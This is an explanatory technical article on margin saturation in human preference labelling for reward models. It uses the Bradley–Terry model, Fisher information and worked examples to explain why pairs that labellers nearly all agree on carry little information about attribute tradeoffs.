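# Margin saturation in human preference labelling: why obvious comparisons bring high agreement and little information

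## Pairwise preference labels and the Bradley–Terry model

A pairwise preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, called a labeller, judged to be better. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to train a model towards what people want when nobody can write the goal down as a rule. Margin saturation occurs when one response is so much better than the other that nearly every labeller chooses it, so the label carries very little information about how labellers weigh one quality against another.

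*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" to contrast a one-sentence answer with a long, formatted one. Suppose a labeller sees this prompt twice. The first time, they compare a full answer with a response that repeats the question and breaks off. The full answer recommends a fixed wake time, morning light, a caffeine cut-off and a cool, dark room, and closes by saying that persistent trouble merits seeing a clinician. The second time, they compare the same full answer with a shorter one that names two basic habits and urges the user to see a doctor before trying anything else.

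The label on the broken pair mostly shows that the labeller was paying attention, and researchers include such pairs to check this. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), raters chose which of two candidate layouts was closer to a reference. For every ten real pairs, they also saw one attention check that paired a strong candidate with an empty, "broken" one. The label on the second pair is much less predictable. A labeller who picks the full answer gives a little evidence that they value detail above caution.

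### How developers collect labels and use them

Comparison is popular because it is easy. Most people can pick the better of two answers to a medical or legal question even if they could not write a good one themselves. In a typical interface, as Lambert describes it, the labeller holds a conversation with a model, receives two candidate replies and picks one. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, but developers often reduce this to a win or loss before training. The chosen reply only has to be better than the other, so a label can be sound even when both replies are wrong.

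In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how they built an open dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. They drew prompts from real conversations with chatbots and generated the two responses to each prompt with two different models, chosen from a pool of 17 that included models with 2 billion and 340 billion parameters. Three to five people judged each pair independently and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part, and those who judged code or science questions needed work experience or a degree in the field. Lambert puts even a smaller commercial contract for preference data at around $500,000, so it matters how much each label contributes.

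Developers then train a reward model to give preferred responses higher scores. They usually start with a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small linear layer that turns the model's internal summary of the prompt and response into a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that number stands in for the labellers' judgement. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses. Direct preference optimisation, the main alternative to RLHF, does without a separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs.

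A language model at this stage seldom produces gibberish. Most of the responses the reward model has to rank will be competent but differ in emphasis, like the two serious answers about sleep, and the language model will shift towards whichever kind scores higher. Errors in how the reward model balances detail against caution therefore matter a good deal, even if it never prefers a broken response.

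### From a difference in reward to a probability

The standard statistical treatment starts by supposing that every response has a true reward, a number for how good it is as an answer to its prompt. The margin of a pair, written Δ, is the true reward of the first response minus the true reward of the second. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that the first response beats the second with probability

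P(first beats second) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any margin into a probability between 0 and 1. It follows from a simpler rule in which each response has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strengths are e^r₁ and e^r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, the first response wins with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Dividing the top and bottom by e^r₁ gives the sigmoid of r₁ − r₂.

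The odds that the first response wins are e^Δ to 1, so the margin Δ is the logarithm of those odds. At a margin of 0, each response has a 50% chance of winning. The better response's chance rises to 73% at a margin of 1, 88% at 2, 98.2% at 4 and 99.8% at 6. Going from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points, while going from 4 to 6 adds about one and a half. Margin saturation refers to this flattening of the curve.

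To model how labellers trade one quality for another, we can write the reward of a response as a weighted sum of its scores on each attribute. The weights w give how much each attribute counts. The feature difference z is the first response's score minus the second's on each attribute, and the margin is the weighted sum of these differences, w·z.

The sleep example uses two attributes, detail and caution, with invented scores. The full answer scores 4 on detail and 1 on caution, the short answer scores 2 on both, and the broken response scores 0 on both. Suppose detail has a weight of 0.8 and caution a weight of 1.2. The feature difference between the full and short answers is (2, −1), so the margin is 0.8 × 2 − 1.2 × 1 = 0.4, and the full answer wins 60% of the time. The feature difference between the full answer and the broken response is (4, 1), so the margin is 0.8 × 4 + 1.2 × 1 = 4.4,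 and the full answer wins 98.8% of the time.

A tradeoff is the ratio of two weights. Here it is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5, so one extra point of caution offsets the loss of 1.5 points of detail. The short answer scores one point higher on caution but two points lower on detail, so it narrowly loses. It would win if the tradeoff were above 2.

Now let the labellers care twice as much about caution and exactly as much about detail as before.

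| Pair | Feature difference (detail, caution) | Caution weight 1.2: margin, chance that the full answer wins | Caution weight 2.4: margin, chance that the full answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer against short, cautious answer | (2, −1) | 0.4, 60% | −0.8, 31% |
| Full answer against broken response | (4, 1) | 4.4, 98.8% | 5.6, 99.6% |

Both margins move by 1.2 log-odds units. In the pair of serious answers, this change reverses the majority and shifts the expected share of votes by 29 percentage points. In the broken pair, it shifts the share by less than one point, and a developer would need thousands of labels on similar pairs to detect it.

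### Fitting the weights to the labels

In practice the weights are unknown, and the developer sees only who won. The usual method is maximum likelihood: choose the weights that make the observed labels most probable. With n labelled pairs, and with zᵢ now standing for the features of the winner minus those of the loser in pair i, the estimate is

ŵ = argmax over w of Σᵢ log σ(w·zᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n.

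Most code minimises the negative of this sum, so each pair contributes a loss of −log σ(w·zᵢ). With the first set of weights above, a label that favours the full answer over the short one gives a loss of 0.51, and the opposite label gives 0.91. The two labels push the weights in opposite directions by comparable amounts. On the broken pair, the expected label gives a loss of only 0.01, so fitting it more closely can barely reduce the total. The unexpected label gives a loss of 4.4. It is rare if the model holds, but a labeller can also produce it by clicking the wrong button.

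This is logistic regression on feature differences, an equivalence that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to connect RLHF with older theory. Some studies fit the model with named attributes. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) estimates a separate set of weights for each participant from choices such as which of two hypothetical patients, described by clinical and behavioural attributes, should receive a kidney. The features of a language-model reward are harder to interpret. They are the network's internal numbers, 4,096 of them for a model such as Mistral 7B according to Liu and colleagues, and no single one need correspond to "caution". Training also usually adjusts the features along with the weights. The two-attribute example is therefore a simplification, though the loss has the same form.

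Comparison labels determine rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to the reward of every response leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so every probability and every loss stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant can even differ from one prompt to the next, since labellers normally compare responses to the same prompt. A reward of 3 therefore does not mean that a response is good in any absolute sense. Because only differences matter, the labels would also give no evidence about the reward's weight on caution if the two responses in every pair were equally cautious.

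By contrast, the sigmoid fixes the scale of the reward according to how consistent labellers are. If their choices became more erratic, so that every margin halved in log-odds, the fitted weights would also halve, but the tradeoff would stay the same because it is the ratio of the weights. This is one reason to focus on the tradeoff rather than on either weight alone.

### What the model assumes about labellers

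In 1927, the psychometrician L. L. Thurstone proposed a model for measuring preference through paired comparisons, with normally distributed judgements. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model named after them in 1952. Its best-known early use was ranking competitors from their match results.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, give one set of assumptions that would justify applying the Bradley–Terry model to human judgements. Each response has a single fixed utility. Each labeller perceives that utility with a personal bias and picks the response that seems better. The difference between a labeller's biases for the two responses is drawn from a standard logistic distribution, independently for each pair and labeller. Under these assumptions, a probability of 60% means that 60% of randomly chosen labellers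 would favour the first response. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives a Thurstone-type model, whose probability curve also flattens at large margins.

These are strong assumptions, and nobody seems to defend them as literally true. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways they fail. First, people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different attribute dominates each comparison, and no single reward can reproduce that cycle. Second, labellers differ in what they value. If half of them care mainly about detail and half mainly about caution, a 50% split on the sleep answers looks the same as a split among identical labellers who find the two answers equally good. The paper cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot recover the underlying mix of preferences.

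Preference labels can also be distorted by inattention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes the reward a person would assign after considering everything relevant from the label they actually give, which reflects only what they attended to. A labeller who skims may reward length and miss a dangerous omission. The fitted weights then reflect what people notice, and a developer who interprets them as what people value will be misled.

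People still use the model despite these objections, mostly because it is simple and often works well enough. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that its exact probabilities hardly matter, because a reward model used to choose between responses only has to put them in the right order. That seems right, but the order of the two serious sleep answers depends on whether the tradeoff is above or below 2, so a developer who cares only about order still has to learn the tradeoff.

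Ordinary practice suggests learning from the labels that people agree on. Wang and colleagues discarded the comparisons on which their annotators differed widely, and they present the high agreement among the remaining labels as a sign of quality. When five strangers read the same two responses and all choose the same one, the label is reproducible, unlikely to be a slip, and easy for a reward model to learn. Doubling the weight on caution changed the expected label for the broken sleep answer by less than one percentage point, yet by this standard that answer is better data than the cautious one.

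## How agreement and information change with the margin

A labeller who rejects the broken sleep answer confirms that it is worse, which the developer already knew. The developer also needs to know how much better one response is than another, because the learned weights have to reproduce those margins. Fisher information measures how precisely labels determine an unknown number such as a margin. It has a short formula for a Bradley–Terry label.

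### What one label reveals about a margin

Suppose a pair has margin Δ, so the first response wins with probability p = σ(Δ). Let y be 1 if the labeller picks the first response and 0 if they pick the second. The log-likelihood of the label is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

ℓ(Δ) = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). If we differentiate the log-likelihood and substitute this slope, most of the terms cancel:

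dℓ/dΔ = y − p.

The difference y − p is the actual label minus the predicted one. Stanford's course materials *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe it as surprise, since an unexpected result moves the estimate a lot while an expected one barely moves it. The Elo system in chess uses the same rule, changing a player's rating after each game in proportion to y − p.

Fisher information is the average of the squared surprise over the labels the model could produce. The first response wins with probability p, giving a squared surprise of (1 − p)². It loses with probability 1 − p, giving p². The information in one label about its margin is therefore

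I(Δ) = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variance of a preference label peaks at 0.25 when the two responses are equally good and falls towards zero as either becomes the certain winner. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares an obvious pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result reveals little about how good either player is.

Information adds up over independent labels, and by the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of any unbiased estimate is at least one divided by the total information. A hundred labels on two equally good responses carry a total of 25, so the standard error of the estimated margin can be as low as 0.2 log-odds units. A hundred labels at a margin of 6 carry a total of only 0.25, so the standard error is at least 2. In practice the estimate is even worse, because at this margin there is a 78% chance that all hundred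 labellers choose the same response. The maximum likelihood estimate is then infinite, since a larger margin always fits a unanimous vote better.

### Why high agreement means low information

Agreement is the probability that two labellers who judge the same pair independently give the same answer. If each picks the first response with probability p, both pick it with probability p² and both reject it with probability (1 − p)². Hence

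A = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p), and so I = (1 − A) / 2.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a label gives about the margin is half the probability that two labellers disagree, so higher agreement means less information. This relationship follows from the model by arithmetic and needs no experimental support, but it does depend on the model being correct.

| Margin | Probability that the better response wins | Agreement | Information per label | Labels needed to match one toss-up label |
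|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.607 | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.910 | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.0066 | 38 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.0025 | 101 |

Information falls slowly at first as the margin grows. A margin of 1 reduces it by only about a fifth, so the developer doesn't need to find perfectly balanced pairs. By a margin of 3, labellers agree 91% of the time, and the developer needs five or six labels to learn as much as from one label on a balanced pair. In the sleep example, the two serious answers have a margin of 0.4, an agreement of 52% and an information of 0.240. The full answer and the broken one have a margin of 4.4, an agreement of 98% and an information of 0.012, so it takes 20 labels on this pair to provide as much information as one on the serious pair.

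Researchers more often use this algebra to argue that labels are good. *TripScore* (2025), which builds a reward for travel plans, reports that pairs of annotators agreed on a three-way choice about 72% of the time, and infers that a typical annotator matches the underlying truth about 84% of the time. With two options and equally accurate annotators, its formula for agreement reduces to p² + (1 − p)². The inference is reasonable for checking whether labels are correct. But when a pair has a wide margin, p is close to 1, which makes the labels both accurate and uninformative.

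The last rows of the table follow a simple pattern. Written in terms of the margin, the information is

p(1 − p) = e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ))².

Once the margin passes about 3, the denominator is close to 1 and the information is close to e^(−Δ), so each further log-odds unit divides the information by about 2.7. The information falls this way because the probability that a labeller picks the worse response is also close to e^(−Δ). Labels at a margin of 5 differ from labels at a margin of 6 only in how often labellers pick the worse response, which is about seven times in a thousand at 5 and two or three times in a thousand at 6.

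### Other response curves

The identity between agreement and information is special to the logistic curve. For any curve g(Δ) that gives the probability of choosing the first response, the same derivation yields

I(Δ) = g′(Δ)² / (g(Δ)(1 − g(Δ))),

where g′ is the slope. For the sigmoid, the slope equals g(1 − g), and the fraction simplifies to p(1 − p). Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, uses this expression to represent the effort of telling similar options apart. If the decision maker starts with no idea where on the scale the options lie, and the payoff from one action rises steadily along that scale, the best use of effort gives an S-shaped curve. It is steepest where the better action changes and flattens where the evidence clearly favours one side. Some flattening is therefore to be expected even from people who allocate their effort sensibly.

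The main alternative to the logistic curve is the probit, the cumulative normal curve of Thurstone-type models. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses it to choose which comparisons to ask about. The two curves are nearly identical near a toss-up but differ in the tail, because normally distributed noise hardly ever reverses a large difference.

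A third curve allows for carelessness. Suppose a labeller answers at random on a share λ of pairs, whatever the margin, and follows the sigmoid on the rest. This share is the lapse rate, and the curve becomes

g(Δ) = (1 − λ)σ(Δ) + λ/2.

The table below compares the three, using values calculated from the general formula. The probit is scaled to match the logistic's slope at a margin of 0.

| Margin | Information: logistic | Information: probit | Information: logistic with 5% random labels |
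|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.226 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.138 | 0.084 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.0070 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

Saturation starts at a larger margin under the probit model than under the logistic model, but then becomes more severe. One toss-up label carries as much information as about 470 labels at a margin of 6 under the probit model, compared with 101 under the logistic model.

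Lapses are more worrying, because every real group of labellers has them. If labellers answer 5% of pairs at random, a toss-up label loses a tenth of its information, but the information in a label at a margin of 6 falls from 0.0025 to about 0.0002. The developer learns about a large margin by counting dissents, and at this margin dissents caused by lapses outnumber genuine ones by more than ten to one. It would take roughly 1,100 labels at this margin to match the information in one toss-up label from the same labellers.

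Lapses also invalidate the formula that relates information to agreement, I = (1 − A)/2. At a margin of 6, they lower agreement from 99.5% to 94.7%, and the formula would then give an information of 0.027, about 130 times too high. Disagreement caused by slips, inattention or differences in taste does not make a pair informative about its margin.

Obvious pairs are, however, good for measuring the lapse rate. On a toss-up, careful and careless labellers both choose each response half the time. At a margin of 6, a labeller who never lapses picks the worse response 0.25% of the time, and one who lapses on 5% of pairs picks it 2.7% of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a study of how to monitor and pay annotators, likewise notes that if most comparisons are near 50–50, high-effort and low-effort annotators produce similar data, and telling them apart requires many audited labels. The attention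 checks described earlier therefore use a broken option.

Random labels do much less harm to a ranking built from close comparisons. If 30% of labels are random, a toss-up keeps 49% of its information, so doubling the number of labels roughly makes up the loss. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated rankings built from paired judgements and found that, at moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the ranking. This simulated result concerns the order of many items, not the size of any particular margin.

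Information can stay constant as the curve flattens, because the denominator in the general formula can shrink too. For example, the S-shaped curve g(Δ) = (1 + sin(Δ/2))/2 rises from 50% agreement at a margin of 0 to 100% at about 3.14. Its information stays at 0.25 throughout the rise and is zero beyond it. This exception requires labellers who never err once the margin passes a fixed size. Even a small lapse rate would remove it, because the denominator would no longer shrink to zero along with the slope.

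### Entropy, Fisher information and expected information gain

Another common way to judge how informative a label is uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable the label is. Entropy is 1 bit for a toss-up, 0.13 bits at a margin of 4 and 0.025 bits at a margin of 6. In the Bradley–Terry model, entropy and Fisher information both fall as the margin grows, so ranking pairs by either gives the same order. But high entropy can also come from random labelling. If a labeller chooses by flipping a coin, each label has 1 bit of entropy but carries no information about the responses.

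*Attention Limited Reward Learning* makes this precise by multiplying the margin by an attention factor β, so that the first response wins with probability σ(βΔ). The Fisher information about Δ becomes β²p(1 − p). Halving β on a pair of nearly equal responses leaves the entropy close to 1 bit but cuts the information to a quarter. Houlsby and colleagues point out that algorithms that choose questions by entropy alone can therefore keep returning to questions whose answers are mostly noise.

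Fisher information has a different limitation, which is that it is local. It measures how well a label distinguishes a margin from slightly larger or smaller ones. A developer who has several quite different reward models in mind needs to know whether the label will help to choose between them. Expected information gain measures this. In the form that Houlsby and colleagues use, it is

expected information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction),

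where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. The first term is high when the developer cannot predict the label. The second is low when each plausible model, taken alone, makes a confident prediction. The difference is therefore largest when the models confidently disagree.

If the developer finds the two caution weights from the sleep example, 1.2 and 2.4, equally plausible, identifying the right model takes 1 bit of information. A label on the two serious answers, where the models' predictions are 29 percentage points apart, has an expected information gain of only 0.06 bits. For the broken pair, where the predictions are less than one point apart, the expected gain is 0.0017 bits, about 35 times less.

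When the plausible margins lie close together, expected information gain and Fisher information are closely related. The gain, measured in natural units instead of bits, is approximately

½ × p(1 − p) × (variance of the margin across the plausible models).

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* derives an equivalent formula for labellers with very little attention. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling*, show more generally that many ways of selecting training data by Fisher information approximate measures of this kind. The formula also depends on how much plausible models differ in the margin they predict, which the agreement rate leaves out. If they all predict exactly the same margin for a 50–50 pair, labelling it gives no information.

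#### Labellers who never make mistakes

The argument so far has relied on noise, but its conclusion also holds for perfectly consistent labellers. Suppose that every labeller shares the same weights and always picks the response with the higher reward. Agreement is then 100% on every pair, so we cannot use it to tell which pairs are informative. We can still use expected information gain. On the serious pair, one model predicts that the full answer will win and the other predicts that it will lose, so a single label identifies the right model and provides 1 bit. On the broken pair, both models predict the same winner, so the label provides no information.

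*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar contrast for robots that learn what people want by asking them to compare two movements. In one question, every plausible reward model gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen. In the other, half the models are nearly certain that the person will choose the first option, and half are nearly certain of the second. Before the person responds, the answer to each question has an entropy of 1 bit, but the expected information gain is zero for the first question and nearly 1 bit for the second, even though the second is easy to answer. An easy question can therefore be very informative, as long as the developer does not already know the answer.

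Wide margins make it easiest to learn which response is better, even though they make it hardest to learn by how much. If a developer thought margins of +6 and −6 equally likely, one label would provide 0.975 of the 1 bit needed to identify the better response. For responses only 0.4 apart, a bound in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* implies that identifying the better one with at most a 5% risk of error takes at least 21 labels.

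The paper also measured this difference in an existing experiment, in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Each label carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The experimenters had made each bar equally likely to be the closer one. By contrast, a developer who deliberately pairs a full answer with a broken one knows which answer is better before paying for the label.

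Expected information gain is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on which models the developer considers plausible, and a developer who has wrongly ruled out the truth will miscalculate it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats it as an estimate that rests on assumptions about the data and the model. In the paper's setups, it was often worse than plain entropy at estimating how much a model's predictions would improve in the long run, yet choosing data by it still gave better results. These weaknesses are a reason to distrust small differences in expected information gain between candidate pairs, but hardly a reason to distrust a gap of 35 to 1.

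### The same curve in educational testing

Test designers have used this curve for decades. Many standardised tests are based on a statistical theory called item response theory. In its simplest model, the Rasch model, a pupil of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability p = σ(θ − b). Ability minus difficulty corresponds to the margin. The chapter on elicitation in Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the information in one answer as p(1 − p).

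A question far below the pupil's level therefore reveals very little about their ability. If it is 4 log-odds units too easy, the pupil answers correctly 98% of the time, and 14 such questions provide as much information as one at the right level. Questions that are far too hard are just as uninformative. An adaptive test avoids both by matching each question to the current estimate of the pupil's ability. In an ideal adaptive test, the pupil gets about half the questions wrong, and people don't take this to mean the questions are bad. Preference datasets have no equivalent convention, and a pair that splits the labellers evenly tends to look like a labelling failure.

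Comparative judgement is closer still to preference labelling. Teachers judge which of two pieces of student work, such as essays, is better, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their judgements into a scale. As Jayasinghe and colleagues explain, researchers in this field usually report scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in the fitted scores reflects real differences in quality rather than error. This suits the purpose better than raw agreement because it can be high even when judges often disagree about individual pairs. They cite a review of 101 datasets, which suggests that about ten comparisons per piece of work are usually enough for a reliable scale.

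Jayasinghe and colleagues cite work by Tom Bramley showing that adaptive selection, such as automatically choosing close pairs, can inflate the reliability statistic. The algorithm uses earlier results to decide which pairs to show next, so the comparisons are no longer independent, and the usual calculation can make the scale look more precise than it is.

The parallel with testing is incomplete because a Rasch test measures a single ability, while a reward has a separate weight for each attribute. A label that is informative about its own margin may still provide little information about most of those weights.

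## Why precision falls in every direction at once

A label on the two serious sleep answers provides evidence about only one combination of the detail and caution weights. The full answer scores two points higher on detail and one point lower on caution, so its chance of winning depends only on twice the detail weight minus the caution weight. If the detail weight rose by 1 and the caution weight by 2, the margin would stay the same, and the developer couldn't detect the change from any number of labels on this pair. The developer needs pairs that differ in other ways to estimate both weights. The information matrix measures how much information all the labels together provide about each combination of weights.

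### From one margin to many weights

For a single margin, the slope of the log-likelihood was y − p, the actual label minus the predicted one. The margin is w·z, so a small increase in weight j changes it by zⱼ times that increase, and the slope with respect to the weight is (y − p)zⱼ. The Fisher information for weights j and k is the average product of their two slopes. Since (y − p)² averages p(1 − p), the result is p(1 − p)zⱼzₖ. If zzᵀ stands for the square table with zⱼzₖ in row j and column k, then adding up over independent labels gives

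J = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

With enough labels, the inverse of J approximates the covariance matrix of the maximum likelihood weights. Shen and colleagues interpret each factor in the formula as a requirement. The responses should differ widely in their features, which makes zzᵀ large, and the outcome should be uncertain, which makes p(1 − p) large.

To find the precision of a particular combination of weights, take a direction u of length 1. The information about how far the weights lie along u is

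uᵀJu = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(u·zᵢ)².

A pair contributes no information along u if its responses don't differ in that direction. The eigenvectors of J are perpendicular directions in which the estimate's errors are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the information along its direction. An eigenvalue of 100 means a variance of about 1/100 and a standard error of about 0.1. One label on the serious sleep answers gives eigenvalues of 1.2 and 0, because it provides information along (2, −1) but none at right angles to it.

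### A ceiling on every eigenvalue

Suppose every pair in a dataset has a margin of at least m, in favour of either response. The slope of the sigmoid, σ′(Δ) = p(1 − p), is symmetric around zero and falls as the margin grows, so it is at most σ′(m) for every pair. Let S = Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ be the same matrix without the p(1 − p) factors. Then for any direction u,

uᵀJu = Σᵢ σ′(Δᵢ)(u·zᵢ)² ≤ σ′(m) Σᵢ (u·zᵢ)² = σ′(m) uᵀSu.

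The Courant–Fischer theorem extends this from directions to eigenvalues. It describes the k-th largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix as the outcome of a search over all k-dimensional subspaces: find the value of uᵀJu in the least informative direction of each subspace, and keep the highest value found. Replacing J with σ′(m)S raises or preserves the value in every direction, so it cannot lower the outcome of the search. Therefore

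λₖ(J) ≤ σ′(m) λₖ(S) for every k,

where λₖ is the k-th largest eigenvalue.

If every pair kept its feature differences but were a toss-up, J would equal S/4. Compared with that case, every eigenvalue of J is at least 14 times smaller when all margins are at least 4, and at least 101 times smaller when they are at least 6. Standard errors are at least 3.8 and 10 times larger, respectively. This applies to every combination of weights, so the developer cannot avoid the loss by estimating a different combination from the same labels.

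The ceiling holds the feature differences fixed, but obviously bad responses tend to differ more from good ones. The full sleep answer differs from the broken one by (4, 1), with a squared length of 17, compared with 5 for the serious pair. That narrows the gap in information from a factor of 20 to about 6. Doubling every difference in the broken pair would multiply zzᵀ by 4, but it would also raise the margin from 4.4 to 8.8 and cut p(1 − p) about 80-fold, so the information would fall about 20-fold. Pairs whose large differences cancel are an exception, because their margins stay small.

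### A worked example with a quality gap

Suppose two attributes each have a weight of 0.5, and each pair of responses has a feature difference of either (1, 1) or (1, −1). The first response in every pair comes from a stronger model, which adds a quality gap to its log-odds of being preferred. The developer knows the size of this gap and only has to estimate the two weights. The margin is the gap plus 1 for (1, 1) pairs and the gap alone for (1, −1) pairs.

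With one pair of each kind, S has two equal eigenvalues of 2. The eigenvectors of J correspond to raising both weights together and to raising one while lowering the other. The (1, 1) pair supplies all the information about the sum of the weights, and the (1, −1) pair supplies all the information about their difference. The eigenvalues of J are 2σ′(gap + 1) and 2σ′(gap).

| Quality gap | Eigenvalues, one pair of each kind | Standard errors along the two directions, 1,000 pairs of each kind | Standard error of each weight | Standard error of the tradeoff |
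|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.393 and 0.500 | 0.050 and 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.013 and 0.035 | 0.27 and 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.0018 and 0.0049 | 0.74 and 0.45 | 0.61 | 1.3 |

With no gap, 2,000 labels give each weight a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.59. At a gap of 4, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.95. At a gap of 6, it runs from −0.7 to 1.7, so the developer cannot tell whether either attribute makes a response better or worse. To get the same precision at a gap of 6 as with no gap, the developer would need about 216,000 of the (1, 1) pairs and 101,000 of the (1, −1) pairs, even though two labellers would agree on more than 99% of these pairs.

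In practice the developer would seldom know the gap and would have to estimate it too, which can only make matters worse. Treat the gap as one more unknown, with its own row and column in the information matrix. The information left for the weights is

J_ww − J_wg J_gw / J_gg,

where w marks the weights and g the gap. The subtracted matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot add information in any direction. It represents the evidence that the labels cannot credit to the weights, because a change in the gap would explain it equally well.

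The stronger model's response scores one point higher on the first attribute in every pair, so that attribute's weight is always added to the gap. No number of labels can separate the two, so the standard error of the first weight becomes infinite. The standard error of the second weight doesn't change, because the developer can still estimate that weight by comparing the two kinds of pairs. To estimate the first weight, the developer would need some pairs in which the stronger model's response is no better on the first attribute.

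### Saturation and missing coverage

An unknown gap leaves one direction with no information, which is a different problem from saturation. Coverage is missing when the labelled pairs do not differ along some direction that matters. S itself then has an eigenvalue at or near zero, however uncertain the outcomes are. Three datasets of 2,000 pairs from the example, with the gap known again, show the difference between missing coverage and saturation.

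| Dataset | Eigenvalues of S | Eigenvalues of J |
|---|---|---|
| No gap, half (1, 1) and half (1, −1) | 2,000 and 2,000 | 393 and 500 |
| Gap of 6, half (1, 1) and half (1, −1) | 2,000 and 2,000 | 1.8 and 4.9 |
| No gap, all (1, 1) | 4,000 and 0 | 786 and 0 |

More labels on the same pairs would help the saturated dataset, but ten times as many would raise its eigenvalues only to 18 and 49. Replacing the weaker responses with stronger ones would work better, because it would shrink the margins. Neither smaller margins nor more labels of the same kind would help the dataset of (1, 1) pairs. That dataset needs pairs that differ along the missing direction, and a few hundred (1, −1) pairs would be enough.

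Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a problem with four possible responses and poor coverage. Always choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many labels the developer collects. They propose pessimism, which lowers a response's estimated reward when its features are poorly represented in the data. In the same problem, the loss under pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. Pessimism makes the developer less likely to choose a response because of a poorly supported estimate, but it doesn't supply the missing information about that response.

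A zero eigenvalue can also be harmless. If every response has its own score, one eigenvalue is always zero, because adding a constant to all the scores changes no comparison.

S depends only on the feature differences, so the developer can check coverage before paying for any labels. The developer can check for saturation by comparing J with S along a direction u. The ratio uᵀJu / uᵀSu is a weighted average of p(1 − p) that gives the most weight to pairs that differ most along u. It lies between 0 and 0.25 and, unlike the eigenvalues, does not depend on the units of the attributes. A ratio near 0.25 with little total information points to missing coverage or too few labels, while a ratio near 0.01 points to saturation. Saturation can also occur together with missing coverage or too few labels.

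The difficulty is estimating p. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) notes that maximum likelihood tends to give overconfident probabilities when the signal is strong. Using those probabilities would make the data look more saturated than they are. Repeated labels on the same pairs offer a check, but labellers' lapses bias that estimate in the opposite direction because they look like real uncertainty.

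### Unequal margins change the shape of the matrix

In the example, the eigenvalues of S are equal, but those of J are not. The larger eigenvalue of J is 1.3 times the smaller with no gap, and 2.7 times at a gap of 6. They differ because the (1, 1) pairs have margins one unit wider, and deep in the tail each extra unit divides the information by about e. Saturation therefore reduces precision in every direction, but not by the same factor, so J can be unbalanced even when the feature differences are perfectly balanced.

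The effect is much stronger when only some pairs are close. In *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, Chen and Mazumdar (2026) study logistic regression with features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Applied to preferences, this makes the margins normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation R, the length of the weight vector. They report that the error in the estimated direction of the weights is of order √(d/(nR)), where d is the number of weights and n the number of labels, so the direction gets easier to estimate as R grows. They also prove that, even when the direction is known exactly, no method can estimate R with an error of smaller order than √(R³/n), which increases with R.

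A larger R widens the margins, but some pairs remain close, and these still give information about the direction of the weights, which alone determines the tradeoffs. At R = 10, about one pair in six has a margin below 2, and those pairs carry about three-quarters of the information about direction. The feature difference in a close pair lies nearly at right angles to the weights, so the label gives information about their direction but almost none about their length. At R = 10, the information matrix has about 0.039 per label at right angles to the weights and 0.0012 along them, a ratio of 32.

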